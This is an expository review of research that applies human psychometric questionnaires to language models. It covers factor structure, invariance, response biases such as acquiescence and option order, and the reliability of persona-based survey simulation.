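A test of invariance needs answers from many respondents in each group. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues used 100 persona prompts to get these from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each prompt described a fictional person in a few statements, for example that they are vegan, practise yoga and work in marketing. The models filled in the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, once for each persona. The researchers then looked for five components, groups of items whose answers vary together. In human samples, each component contains the items for one trait, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items load with opposite signs. None of the models clearly reproduced this pattern.

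The researchers also used confirmatory factor analysis, which specifies in advance which items belong together and measures how well this structure reproduces the correlations in the answers. The table shows the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and by convention should be at least 0.95. For each model, the first number comes from runs in which the model could see its earlier answers, and the second from runs in which it saw each item alone.

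| Assumed structure | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per trait, each trait analysed separately | 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Three sub-traits per trait, each trait analysed separately | 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.61 / 0.46 |
| All five traits together | 0.71 (another questionnaire) | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.32 / 0.29 |

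In the first row, the assumed structure fits GPT-4's answers about as well as it fits people's, although neither fit is good. When the analysis allows for sub-traits, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion, the human fit improves and GPT-4's gets worse. The questionnaire's developers reached acceptable or nearly acceptable values for people by also allowing for a general tendency to agree. With that addition, the calculation produced no solution for any of the language models. Because the assumed structure did not fit the models' answers, Sühr and colleagues could not formally compare loadings and intercepts.

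A researcher who checked only Cronbach's alpha would have missed all this, because alpha is high whenever items correlate, whatever the reason. When Llama 2 could see its earlier answers, its average alpha was 0.94, higher than the 0.87 for people.

An appendix to the position paper, which Sühr and colleagues revised in May 2026, compares GPT-4's loadings with people's for the item about being inventive. The researchers gave GPT-4 the BFI-2 personality test 100 times without a persona, at a temperature of 1. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25 for GPT-4 and 0.60 for people, so the trait explained about 6 percent of the variation in GPT-4's answers to the item, compared with 36 percent for people. GPT-4's loading on neuroticism was almost as high, at 0.24. The researchers had to exclude another 18 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

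This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human loading describes differences between 470 people, while GPT-4's describes differences between runs of one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, their open-mindedness would hardly change between sittings, and most of the variation would come from mood or indecision. We would expect low loadings from that person too, although the test works for people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute.

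The same objection applies to *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024), which compared 365 British adults with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One questionnaire covered six personality traits and another covered dark traits such as sadism. On the six-trait questionnaire, the human answers had only a mediocre fit of 0.75, but a more open-ended analysis found largely sensible groups of items. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the groups were mostly arbitrary, and the largest consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, which suggests response bias. GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little for any factor analysis.

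Peereboom and colleagues also note that, judged by average scores alone, GPT-3.5 would seem more sadistically cruel than people, which would be alarming in a widely used system. But its runs with high scores on cruelty also tended to score high on honesty and humility, with a correlation of 0.40. In people the correlation was −0.33, as expected for such opposite traits. GPT-4's correlation of −0.22 had the expected sign, so a researcher who stopped there might have taken it as evidence that the questionnaires work for GPT-4, even though the items did not group by trait in its answers.

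These models are now old. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, against a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. Each model received 11 facts about each of 100 of these employees, such as age, education and role, and filled in four work questionnaires as that person. To compare the loadings of people and models, the researchers used Tucker's coefficient:

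φ = Σ (human loading × model loading) / √(Σ human loading² × Σ model loading²)

The sums run over all items, and φ is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional. Because researchers first pair up the factors that look most alike, φ can be high by chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the item labels 500 times and recalculated φ each time.

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models clearly above chance |
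|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes towards change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

On work performance, every model with a usable solution did better than chance. This result is more human-like than the one Sühr and colleagues obtained in 2023, though the questionnaires and personas also differ. The slightly higher φ for work engagement is weaker evidence, because shuffled labels produce 0.76. None of the averages reaches 0.95, a common threshold for treating two factors as equivalent. Even a φ of 1 would not establish metric invariance, because φ stays the same if all of a model's loadings are half as large as the human ones. The models' answers also tended to distinguish traits less clearly than people's did. By a common criterion, 67 percent of subscale pairs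 were too similar to count as separate, compared with 33 percent for people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also attempted a formal invariance check, but the calculations did not converge reliably with so few respondents.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy and well-being, using no personas in the main analysis. A single component explained 47.1 percent of the variation in questionnaire scores between models. It seems to reflect partly how readily a model agrees with statements about inner experience and partly how much it favours socially desirable answers. Ratings of the items on these two qualities and four others explained only 22.1 percent of the variation in how closely items were related to the component, so much of its meaning is still unknown.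 The study also had no human sample to show how large such a component would be for people. Still, scores on one empathy questionnaire had an absolute correlation of 0.95 with the component, so two models with different empathy scores may differ mainly in how readily they claim feelings.

### The charge of an ontological error

Sühr and colleagues argue that reading human traits from such scores is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing there is to measure. They compare it to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean that it had died.

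Their first argument is that developers choose a test's items and estimate its loadings for a particular human population, which doesn't include language models. Their second is that the Big Five may be the wrong traits to look for in models, even if some loadings happened to match. Psychologists arrived at the five traits by describing how people, who have bodies and live among others, differ in thinking, feeling and behaving. Models may differ from each other in other ways.

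The label is stronger than the argument supports. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that language models lack personality, whereas we know that a robot arm has no pulse. They object that researchers interpret the scores without first checking that the test works for models. That is a mistake about evidence, and an unvalidated score could still be correct.

Their demand for invariance may also be too strict. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a dispute over whether researchers need invariance even when they compare countries. Welzel, who created the index of values that the benchmark uses, rejects the requirement of strict invariance. Sokolov found that the index lacks invariance across countries, except for one part on pro-choice attitudes. The human answers in the studies by Sühr and by Peereboom also fell short of the usual standards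 of fit. It would be unfair to reject a test for models because of a flaw that also appears with people. In both studies, however, the items grouped largely by trait in the human answers but not in the models' answers.

Sühr and colleagues call for tests made for AI, based on how models actually differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) builds one from statements about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The 25 models answered each of 300 items 30 times. Their answers to the 240 direct statements formed five factors that had little in common with the Big Five, including guardedness, deference and verbosity. The factors were nearly identical in the two halves of the runs, with φ of at least 0.957.

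The confirmatory fit of these factors was only 0.53. Contreras also measured the same tendencies with short scenarios, and the resulting order of the models was almost unrelated to the order from the direct statements (average correlation −0.07). Most of the self-reports also failed to predict how people rated the models' behaviour. Writing items about chatbots avoids the mismatch with human traits, but it does not ensure that the answers measure what the items describe.

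### Studies that report valid measurement

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related characteristics. Each model answered them under 1,250 different prompts, which combined 50 short biographies with different wordings of the instructions.

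The researchers counted a model's scores as valid only if its answers were consistent within each scale and its scores for the same trait correlated strongly across the two questionnaires. On average, that correlation had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40. Correlations with the 11 other tests had to be at least as strong as in people, and in the same direction. Some models met these standards under certain prompts, and larger, instruction-tuned models did better.

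These conditions are demanding because a model would fail them if a single answering habit produced all its scores. Its extraversion scores would then correlate with its agreeableness scores about as strongly as with its extraversion scores on the other questionnaire. But correlations do not change when every score shifts by the same amount. If a model's scores were all one point too high, the same personas would still score as extraverted relative to the others on both questionnaires, but every comparison with human norms would be wrong. The conditions therefore do not test for scalar invariance. Serapio-García and colleagues also examined how items group into factors only in an exploratory analysis.

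The study that tested Google's PaLM models and the one by Sühr and colleagues took their personas from the same collection of dialogues but reached different conclusions. Their methods help explain the disagreement, since the PaLM study mainly correlated total scores, while Sühr and colleagues examined the items behind the totals. The studies also used different questionnaires and mostly different models. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the PaLM study's 300-item test may be more reliable, or that the PaLM models, which they did not test, were better at imitating a range of people.

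In their 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits "synthetic", and the differences they analysed came from the biographies and the wording of the prompts. Their results are good evidence that some models can portray a character consistently across questionnaires, but they do not show that a model without a persona has a personality. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes the method as a framework for validating an AI evaluation and testing how well it predicts behaviour. Sühr and colleagues also want validation before anyone interprets a score, but the two groups disagree about how much is enough.

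In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 a survey about Amazon's product recommendations. Its 13 statements ask whether the recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. According to the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of why people adopt technology, perceived usefulness and ease of use should predict that intention. The models' answers hardly varied between runs, so the researchers began each run with a random answer to a random question and let the model continue. They ran each model 500 times this way and also surveyed 248 people.

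The items loaded highly on the expected factors, except for one item in Llama 2's answers. Usefulness and ease of use both predicted the intention to buy in people and in all four models, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that the theory also applies to the models. The effect sizes support that conclusion less well.

| Effect on intention to buy | People | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
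|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Ease of use | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Ease of use matters about three times as much as usefulness for people, but usefulness matters more for every model. A positive sign is also a weak test, because all 13 statements are favourable. If a run begins with "strongly agree" and the model then tends to stay at that end of the scale, every pair of statements will correlate positively whether or not the model links usefulness to buying. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues also fixed the first answer to create variation, but their questionnaire had reverse-keyed items, and they found no five-factor structure. Li and colleagues could strengthen their test by adding statements such as "Product recommendations waste my time".

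In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) used a 567-statement true-or-false version of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). They gave models 100 personas and added descriptions of psychological tendencies at different strengths. For depression, the strong version described someone with a low opinion of their own prospects and abilities. In the larger instruction-tuned models, the matching score rose in 98 to 100 percent of cases with a strong description and fell in 95 to 97 percent with an opposite one. Average alphas were mostly around 0.8, similar to those for people. The questionnaire's built-in checks also identified one unusable model, which had answered "true" 96 percent of the time.

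Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude from this that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models, though they also state that language models have no intrinsic psychological traits. The test does seem to measure how strongly a model portrays a tendency described in its prompt, which is useful for a benchmark of role-playing. But the descriptions resemble the content of the test items, so a model that follows instructions will pass.

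Nor can its scores place a model among people. Vasiliuk and colleagues converted each raw score into a standard one with the formula

T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − mean) / standard deviation

but took the mean and standard deviation from the answers of 41 language models, because models and people differed too much. A T-score of 70 for depression is therefore two standard deviations above the average for models playing personas. A clinician who read it as a human score would be using the wrong norm group.

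### Rankings without traits

Someone who only wants to know which model is better at a task may not need to measure a trait. Sühr and colleagues present this as the main alternative to their view and cite Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who credits benchmarks with much of the progress in machine learning. Hardt argues that benchmarks let researchers rank models and that these rankings tend to be stable. When Recht and colleagues recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks in 2019, accuracy changed considerably but the order of the models stayed much the same.

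Sühr and colleagues agree that such rankings are useful, but point out that they are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models learn in very different ways, so a model that scores above the average person on one test may score below the average person on a similar one.

Even among models, an average score can be a poor measure of general ability. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If extra training raises a model's accuracy in law by 10 percentage points, the model gets about 176 more answers right, but the same improvement in chemistry adds only about 30. The model trained on law would move further up the ranking, but we would hardly call it more intelligent. This is differential item functioning between models, because two models with the same general ability would perform differently on the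 law questions.

Hardt's defence concerns tasks with correct answers and is harder to apply to questionnaires. In Contreras's study, even the models' ranking changed when the format switched from direct statements to scenarios.

### Who are the respondents?

Whether a test is invariant between people and models depends on what counts as a group of models. In the item model, the loading is

b = covariance of answer and trait / variance of trait

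If a single model has a fixed level of extraversion, the variance in the denominator is zero, so we cannot estimate the loading b from its answers alone. This does not mean that the loading is zero, because the trait might still strongly affect the model's answers.

Researchers who repeat the same prompt hope the runs will differ enough to stand in for different people. But a correlation across people need not hold within one respondent. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, yet any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. Likewise, the way a model's answers vary randomly between runs may have little to do with any lasting traits it has. If that variation doesn't show the factors found in human data, this is a good reason not to treat the runs as a sample of people, but weak evidence about the model's personality.

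Persona prompts create more variation, and a researcher who wants to simulate human respondents can reasonably test whether the personas' answers are structured like human answers. In that case, the trait in the formula belongs to the described character. The result also depends on the descriptions. A prompt that mentions only a job and a hobby doesn't specify how anxious the character is, so poor results may come from missing information.

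Different models are the closest counterpart to different people, because each could have its own lasting tendencies. Contreras therefore weighted the repeated runs so that each model counted once, giving a sample of 25. That sample is very small for 240 statements, and the factors were not always stable. For example, leaving out OpenAI's four models reduced the φ for verbosity to 0.61.

More models exist, but Sühr and colleagues note that many of the roughly 4,500 on one public leaderboard derive from very few originals. If n respondents come in groups of m, and answers within a group correlate at r, a standard formula from survey statistics implies that the sample estimates an average about as precisely as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) unrelated respondents would. For 50 models, five from each of ten companies, and a correlation of 0.5, that is 50/3, or about 17. The correlation may be lower in practice,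 since Plisiecki and colleagues found large differences even between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro. It is also unclear which models a representative sample should include, and new ones appear so quickly that its norms could soon be out of date.

Sühr and colleagues point out that, unlike psychologists studying people, researchers can change a model's parameters or training data and see whether its score changes as their theory predicts. For instance, they could train several copies of one model, each to be more cautious than the last, and give each copy a questionnaire about caution. If the scores rose from copy to copy, the researchers could estimate b without collecting hundreds of unrelated models. They would also need to confirm without the questionnaire that the copies differ in caution, perhaps by counting the borderline requests each one refuses.

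## Answer habits that imitate human averages

Suppose someone fills in a ten-item personality scale by ticking 4 ("agree") every time without reading the statements. If five of the items are reverse-keyed, the scorer flips those 4s to 2s and the average is 3.0, close to many human means. If all ten items are forward-keyed, the average is 4.0.

The Big Five Inventory, which Sakai and colleagues gave to GPT-5, contains unequal numbers of the two kinds of items. The table compares the scores a respondent would get by ticking 4 for every item with the human averages those researchers used.

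| Trait | Forward-keyed / reverse-keyed items | Score from ticking 4 throughout | Human mean | Distance in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8 / 2 | 3.60 | 3.98 | −0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 / 4 | 3.11 | 3.55 | −0.6 |
| Extraversion | 5 / 3 | 3.25 | 3.18 | +0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 5 / 4 | 3.11 | 3.66 | −0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 5 / 3 | 3.25 | 3.04 | +0.2 |

This careless respondent is closer to the human average than GPT-5 on all five traits, though only slightly closer on extraversion and agreeableness.

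The same habit cannot explain GPT-5's high scores. Even someone who ticks 5 for every item scores only 3.2 on conscientiousness, while GPT-5 scored 4.69. A respondent can score that high only by agreeing with most of the forward-keyed items and disagreeing with most of the reverse-keyed ones.

### Separating a trait from a habit

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as a sum of these two influences and chance:

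answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of items in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both towards the same end of the scale. If F and R are a respondent's average answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before any flipping, then on average F = trait + bias and R = 2m − trait + bias. Solving for the two unknowns gives

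estimated trait = m + (F − R) / 2

estimated bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

A respondent with F = 4.2 and R = 3.4 on a five-point scale has an estimated trait of 3.4 and an estimated bias of 0.8. The respondent who always ticks 4 has an estimated trait of 3 and an estimated bias of 1. So a trait estimate of 3 can come from a person of average sociability or from someone who didn't read the items, and only the bias estimate distinguishes them.

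The formula also shows what happens on scales that are only partly balanced. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score is, on average,

score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias

The bias cancels out when p is one half and counts in full when p is zero.

In their 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues measured what they called agree bias, which is twice the bias in this formula. They compared three models with 1,015,342 people who had answered the same 50 Big Five items online. The human average was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, so they tended to endorse both a statement and its opposite. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people but still within the ordinary human range.

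### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with each item in a new conversation, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, they calculated the correlation across respondents between F (agreement with items that describe the trait) and R (agreement with items that describe its opposite). The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because F and R rise together.

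| Correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models, without those that gave one answer throughout | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

With enough items for the errors to average out, the correlation ρ depends only on the variances of trait and bias:

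ρ = (variance of bias − variance of trait) / (variance of bias + variance of trait)

Rearranging this gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, the share is (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84 percent among models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9 percent among people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81 to 90 percent among models and from 9 to 16 percent among people.

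These percentages describe differences between models, so we can't conclude that 84 percent of any one model's neuroticism score is bias. A high share can mean that the models' biases vary a lot or that their traits are nearly identical, perhaps because companies train their assistants towards similar manners. For example, if the biases have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the traits one of 0.2, the share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 86 percent. Meyer and colleagues' estimates point to both explanations, since the models differ widely in bias but cluster near the midpoint on the trait.

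The remaining 10 to 19 percent may not be personality either. In this formula, "trait" covers everything that makes a respondent treat opposite statements differently. A model that always picks the more flattering answer agrees less with "I worry about things" than with "I keep my cool", which the formula counts as low neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that social desirability would appear as trait variance. Social desirability could plausibly explain GPT-5's high conscientiousness, which a model could not get by ticking the same number throughout.

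Nobody has yet explained the bias. Training models to please users doesn't seem to explain it, because that should push them all towards "agree", and some lean towards the low end of the scale. Difficulty with negation doesn't seem to explain it either. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", but the correlations hardly changed when the researchers left those items out.

### Why one-sided scales look reliable

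Meyer and colleagues then added 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking, for a total of 29 instruments. Some of the new ones ask respondents to choose between lotteries labelled A and B. Someone who likes risk should choose the riskier lottery whichever letter it has, while someone who prefers the letter B will choose B every time. These problems can therefore be forward-keyed or reverse-keyed, just as statements can.

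Among models, the share of reverse-keyed items almost completely determined how reliable an instrument seemed. The larger the share, the lower the average correlation between items (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 among people). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists normally consider good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero.

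A calculation shows how bias alone can do this. Suppose models differ only in bias, and any two answers correlate at 0.61 before flipping. A scale of ten forward-keyed items then has an alpha of 0.94. Now suppose the same models, with the same bias, answer a scale on which five of the ten items are reverse-keyed. After those five answers are flipped, the 20 pairs of items with the same keying still correlate at +0.61, but the other 25 pairs correlate at −0.61. The average correlation is about −0.07 and alpha is −1.7, an absurd value that any researcher would notice.

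High alphas are weak evidence that a model has a trait when the scale contains only favourable or only forward-keyed statements, because a habit of agreeing can also raise alpha. This objection applies less to Serapio-García and colleagues, who used a 300-item questionnaire that balances forward- and reverse-keyed statements. On that kind of test, a habit of agreeing lowers alpha.

Using equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items is the obvious remedy, but it requires good opposites for every statement. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale for half of the items instead, so that 1 means "strongly agree". This would be easier, but nobody has tested it. Reversing the scale for all of the items didn't help. The MMPI's built-in checks can also help, since Vasiliuk and colleagues found that models above the usual human limit for inconsistent answers produced unreliable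 results.

### Do better models have less bias?

Among Meyer and colleagues' 46 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between size and the amount of bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits and was never statistically significant. The ten proprietary models, which included Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini models, were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion.

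The sample included only ten proprietary models, so the researchers treat the correlations for that group as descriptive. F and R still correlated positively in these models, but less strongly than in the open models. The headline figure of 81 to 90 percent therefore comes from a panel of mostly small and medium-sized open models, and it may be too high for the assistants most people use.

The study also recorded answers at a temperature of zero, which can make a mild preference look like a fixed habit. But for the open models, the researchers also read the answer probabilities directly, and the correlation between balanced keying and apparent reliability remained strong, between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions tested. The study covered only two domains, personality and risk. Bias was larger on the risk instruments, so results from one domain may not carry over to another.

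### A census of language models

Surveys of opinions and living conditions rarely have reverse-keyed items, but researchers can change the order of the answer options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They labelled the options with letters, measured the probability each model assigned to each letter, and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

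A model's answers depended surprisingly little on the question. About half of Americans are female, so people's answers to the question about sex split almost evenly, while nearly everyone says no when asked about having given birth in the past year. The models' answers to the two questions were about equally spread out. To find out why, the researchers shuffled the options and measured

A-bias = average probability of choosing "A" − 1 / number of options

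With two options, a model that always chooses "A" has an A-bias of 0.5, and one whose choices don't depend on the letters has an A-bias of 0. All the models showed a substantial A-bias, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

In another experiment on some of the models, the researchers varied the letters and positions separately and found that the letter usually mattered more. They suspected that models favour "A" because so many English sentences begin with that word. To test this, they relabelled option B as "I", an even more common first word, and small models then preferred "I". When the labels were letters that rarely stand alone, such as R and S, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the preference for particular positions grew.

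Averaging a model's answers over all orders of the options removes its preference for a particular letter. Suppose a model chooses "A" 90 percent of the time, whichever answer it stands for. It answers "male" 90 percent of the time when that option comes first and 10 percent when it comes second, so the average is 50 percent. That is close to the share of men in the American population, but the model would also average 50 percent on whether someone had a baby last year, which is true of far fewer people.

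Models without instruction tuning behaved almost exactly like this, and their averaged answers were close to uniform on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but only the largest models' answers were clearly closer to the census. Even the answers of GPT-4, the model most similar to people, were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

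### Agreement with whoever is most divided

Uniform answers give a misleading result when researchers ask which social group a model resembles. In a hypothetical example, three groups answer three yes-or-no questions, and a model says yes to each question half the time. The table shows the percentage of each group that says yes to each question and the group's average distance from the model in percentage points.

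| Group | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average distance from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| Second | 45 | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Third | 90 | 15 | 80 | 35 |

The model is as close to the second group as to the first, and much farther from the third. But the first two groups have opposite majorities on both questions that have a majority, so the model's closeness to the first group isn't evidence that it shares that group's views. The distance only measures how evenly a group is split, and answering by coin flip would produce the same results.

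Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in two collections of opinion surveys, with about 1,500 and 2,300 questions. An influential study by Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without instruction tuning were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. These groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories, while the groups the study found poorly represented, such as widowed people and those over 65, had the least evenly spread answers. The apparent agreement may therefore reflect how evenly each group's answers were spread more than it reflects the models or their training data. Before shuffling, three large instruction-tuned models did not follow the pattern, so it did not explain every result.

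### From even answers to a single answer

Many instruction-tuned models now have the opposite problem, because their answers vary too little. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o personas and asked it survey questions, running each of 100 persona-question combinations 50 times. In 57 percent of the combinations, it gave the same answer every time. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning on a task with 30 possible numbers. After tuning, all 15 models' answers were less evenly spread. One model's most likely answer was 17 before tuning, with a probability of 18 percent, and 15 afterwards, with a probability of 99 percent.

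Other studies find that models' answers vary less than people's. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the models' answers to a values survey were much more concentrated than human ones. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that people used more of a six-point scale than models did. The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with each other (0.72) than with people's (0.47), so agreement among several models is not independent evidence that they match the human pattern.

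This change can reverse the earlier artefact. A model that always answers yes is 10 points from a group in which 90 percent say yes and 45 points from one in which 55 percent do. It now seems to resemble the group with the strongest consensus, provided it chooses the majority's answer. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found this kind of pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose answers were further from people's on questions where people disagreed more.

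One safeguard is to check whether a model predicts people better than a uniform distribution does. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build this comparison into their score:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of model from people / distance of uniform answers from people)

A perfect prediction scores 100 and uniform answers score 0. The researchers average the denominator over each data set because an evenly divided group would otherwise make it zero. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Unlike the earlier census result, the best score shows that the model's predictions contained information about people. A second baseline that always predicts the most popular answer would help detect models that merely follow the majority.

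### Order and wording in recent models

A fixed correction for option order won't work, because models differ in which position they prefer. In *SCOPE* (2025), several ChatGPT and Llama models favoured the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured the last. *GYROval* adds that telling a model about the shuffling or asking it to reason step by step does not remove the bias. It recommends changing the option order between runs. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did this by reversing the options in half the runs. Reversing them moved the average answers of its small model, Phi-3-mini, by about a fifth of the scale.

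Some newer models are much less sensitive to the order of options. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 83 percent of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 repetitions, 12 of which reversed the options. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which leaned towards the first-listed option by 16 percentage points when it restated its view openly, but towards the last-listed one by 23 points in a yes-or-no format.

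Changing the order of the options is not enough for yes-or-no questions, because a model may be biased toward or against the word "yes" itself. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models about moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Huang varied whether the question was about approving or opposing an action, and whether "yes" or "no" was listed first. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers to the two questions. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option listed last.

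Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had shown almost no bias in the first test, but in this one it preferred the affirmative answer by 0.42, whatever its label or position. Reasoning halved this preference. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model had no clear preference, so a test of easy questions could miss them. Letting the models state their decisions in their own words worked better. Two other models classified these statements and agreed on 99.3 percent of them, and the results matched the models' separate ratings of each action fairly well.

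People tend to say yes when asked whether they agree, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on legal texts and concluded that in English they tend to say "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, but the published counts suggest otherwise. For each of 3,394 statements, each model had to say both whether it agreed and whether it disagreed. A consistent respondent would say "no" to exactly one of the two questions each time, so 50 percent of its answers would be "no".

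| Model | "No" when asked if it agreed | "No" when asked if it disagreed | Share of "no" answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 51% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 35% |

By this measure, GPT-4o has almost no preference for either word, and the other four models say "yes" too often, as people do. Braun instead compared the number of "no" answers with how often each model chose the second option in a neutral version of the question. That comparison works when the model is asked if it agrees, because "no" then corresponds to the second option, but not when it is asked if it disagrees, because "no" then corresponds to the first. The models rejected the statements more often in both of these versions than in the neutral one, but this is a tendency to reject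 statements, not a preference for the word "no".

The resemblance to human acquiescence may still be superficial. One explanation for the human habit is politeness towards an interviewer, and these counts are no evidence that the models have such a motive. In Huang's results, other models lean towards disagreeing.

### Looking for stable differences between models

Once researchers have removed these habits, they can ask whether models still differ in stable ways. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tried to answer this with ratings of words instead of personality items. Ten open models rated words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete they are, how funny, or how strongly people associate them with men or women. The vocabulary contained 107,083 words, and each model gave every rating five times at a temperature of 1, for a total of about 75 million ratings. The researchers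 described each one as

rating = overall mean + word + model bias + idiosyncrasy + noise

The word term is the part of a rating that the models share, and bias is a model's tendency to rate everything high or low. Idiosyncrasy is what remains for a particular model and word once these are removed and the noise is averaged out. Suppose one model rates "storm" 5 and "velvet" 3 on a scale from very feminine to very masculine. A second model that gives 6 and 4 differs from the first only in bias. A third that gives 6 and 2 has the same average as the first but differs from it on both words, and repeating the ratings shows whether this difference is stable.

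On average, the shared word term explained 32.1 percent of the variance and idiosyncrasy explained 16.9 percent. Bias and noise explained the rest. Idiosyncrasy was smallest for how positive or negative words are (4.8 percent) and largest for their association with men or women (34.0 percent). When the researchers simulated ratings without idiosyncrasy, the same analysis attributed less than 0.04 percent of the variance to it, so chance can't explain the result. A model's peculiarities on 13 of the qualities also helped predict its peculiarities on the 14th, 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' peculiarities did.

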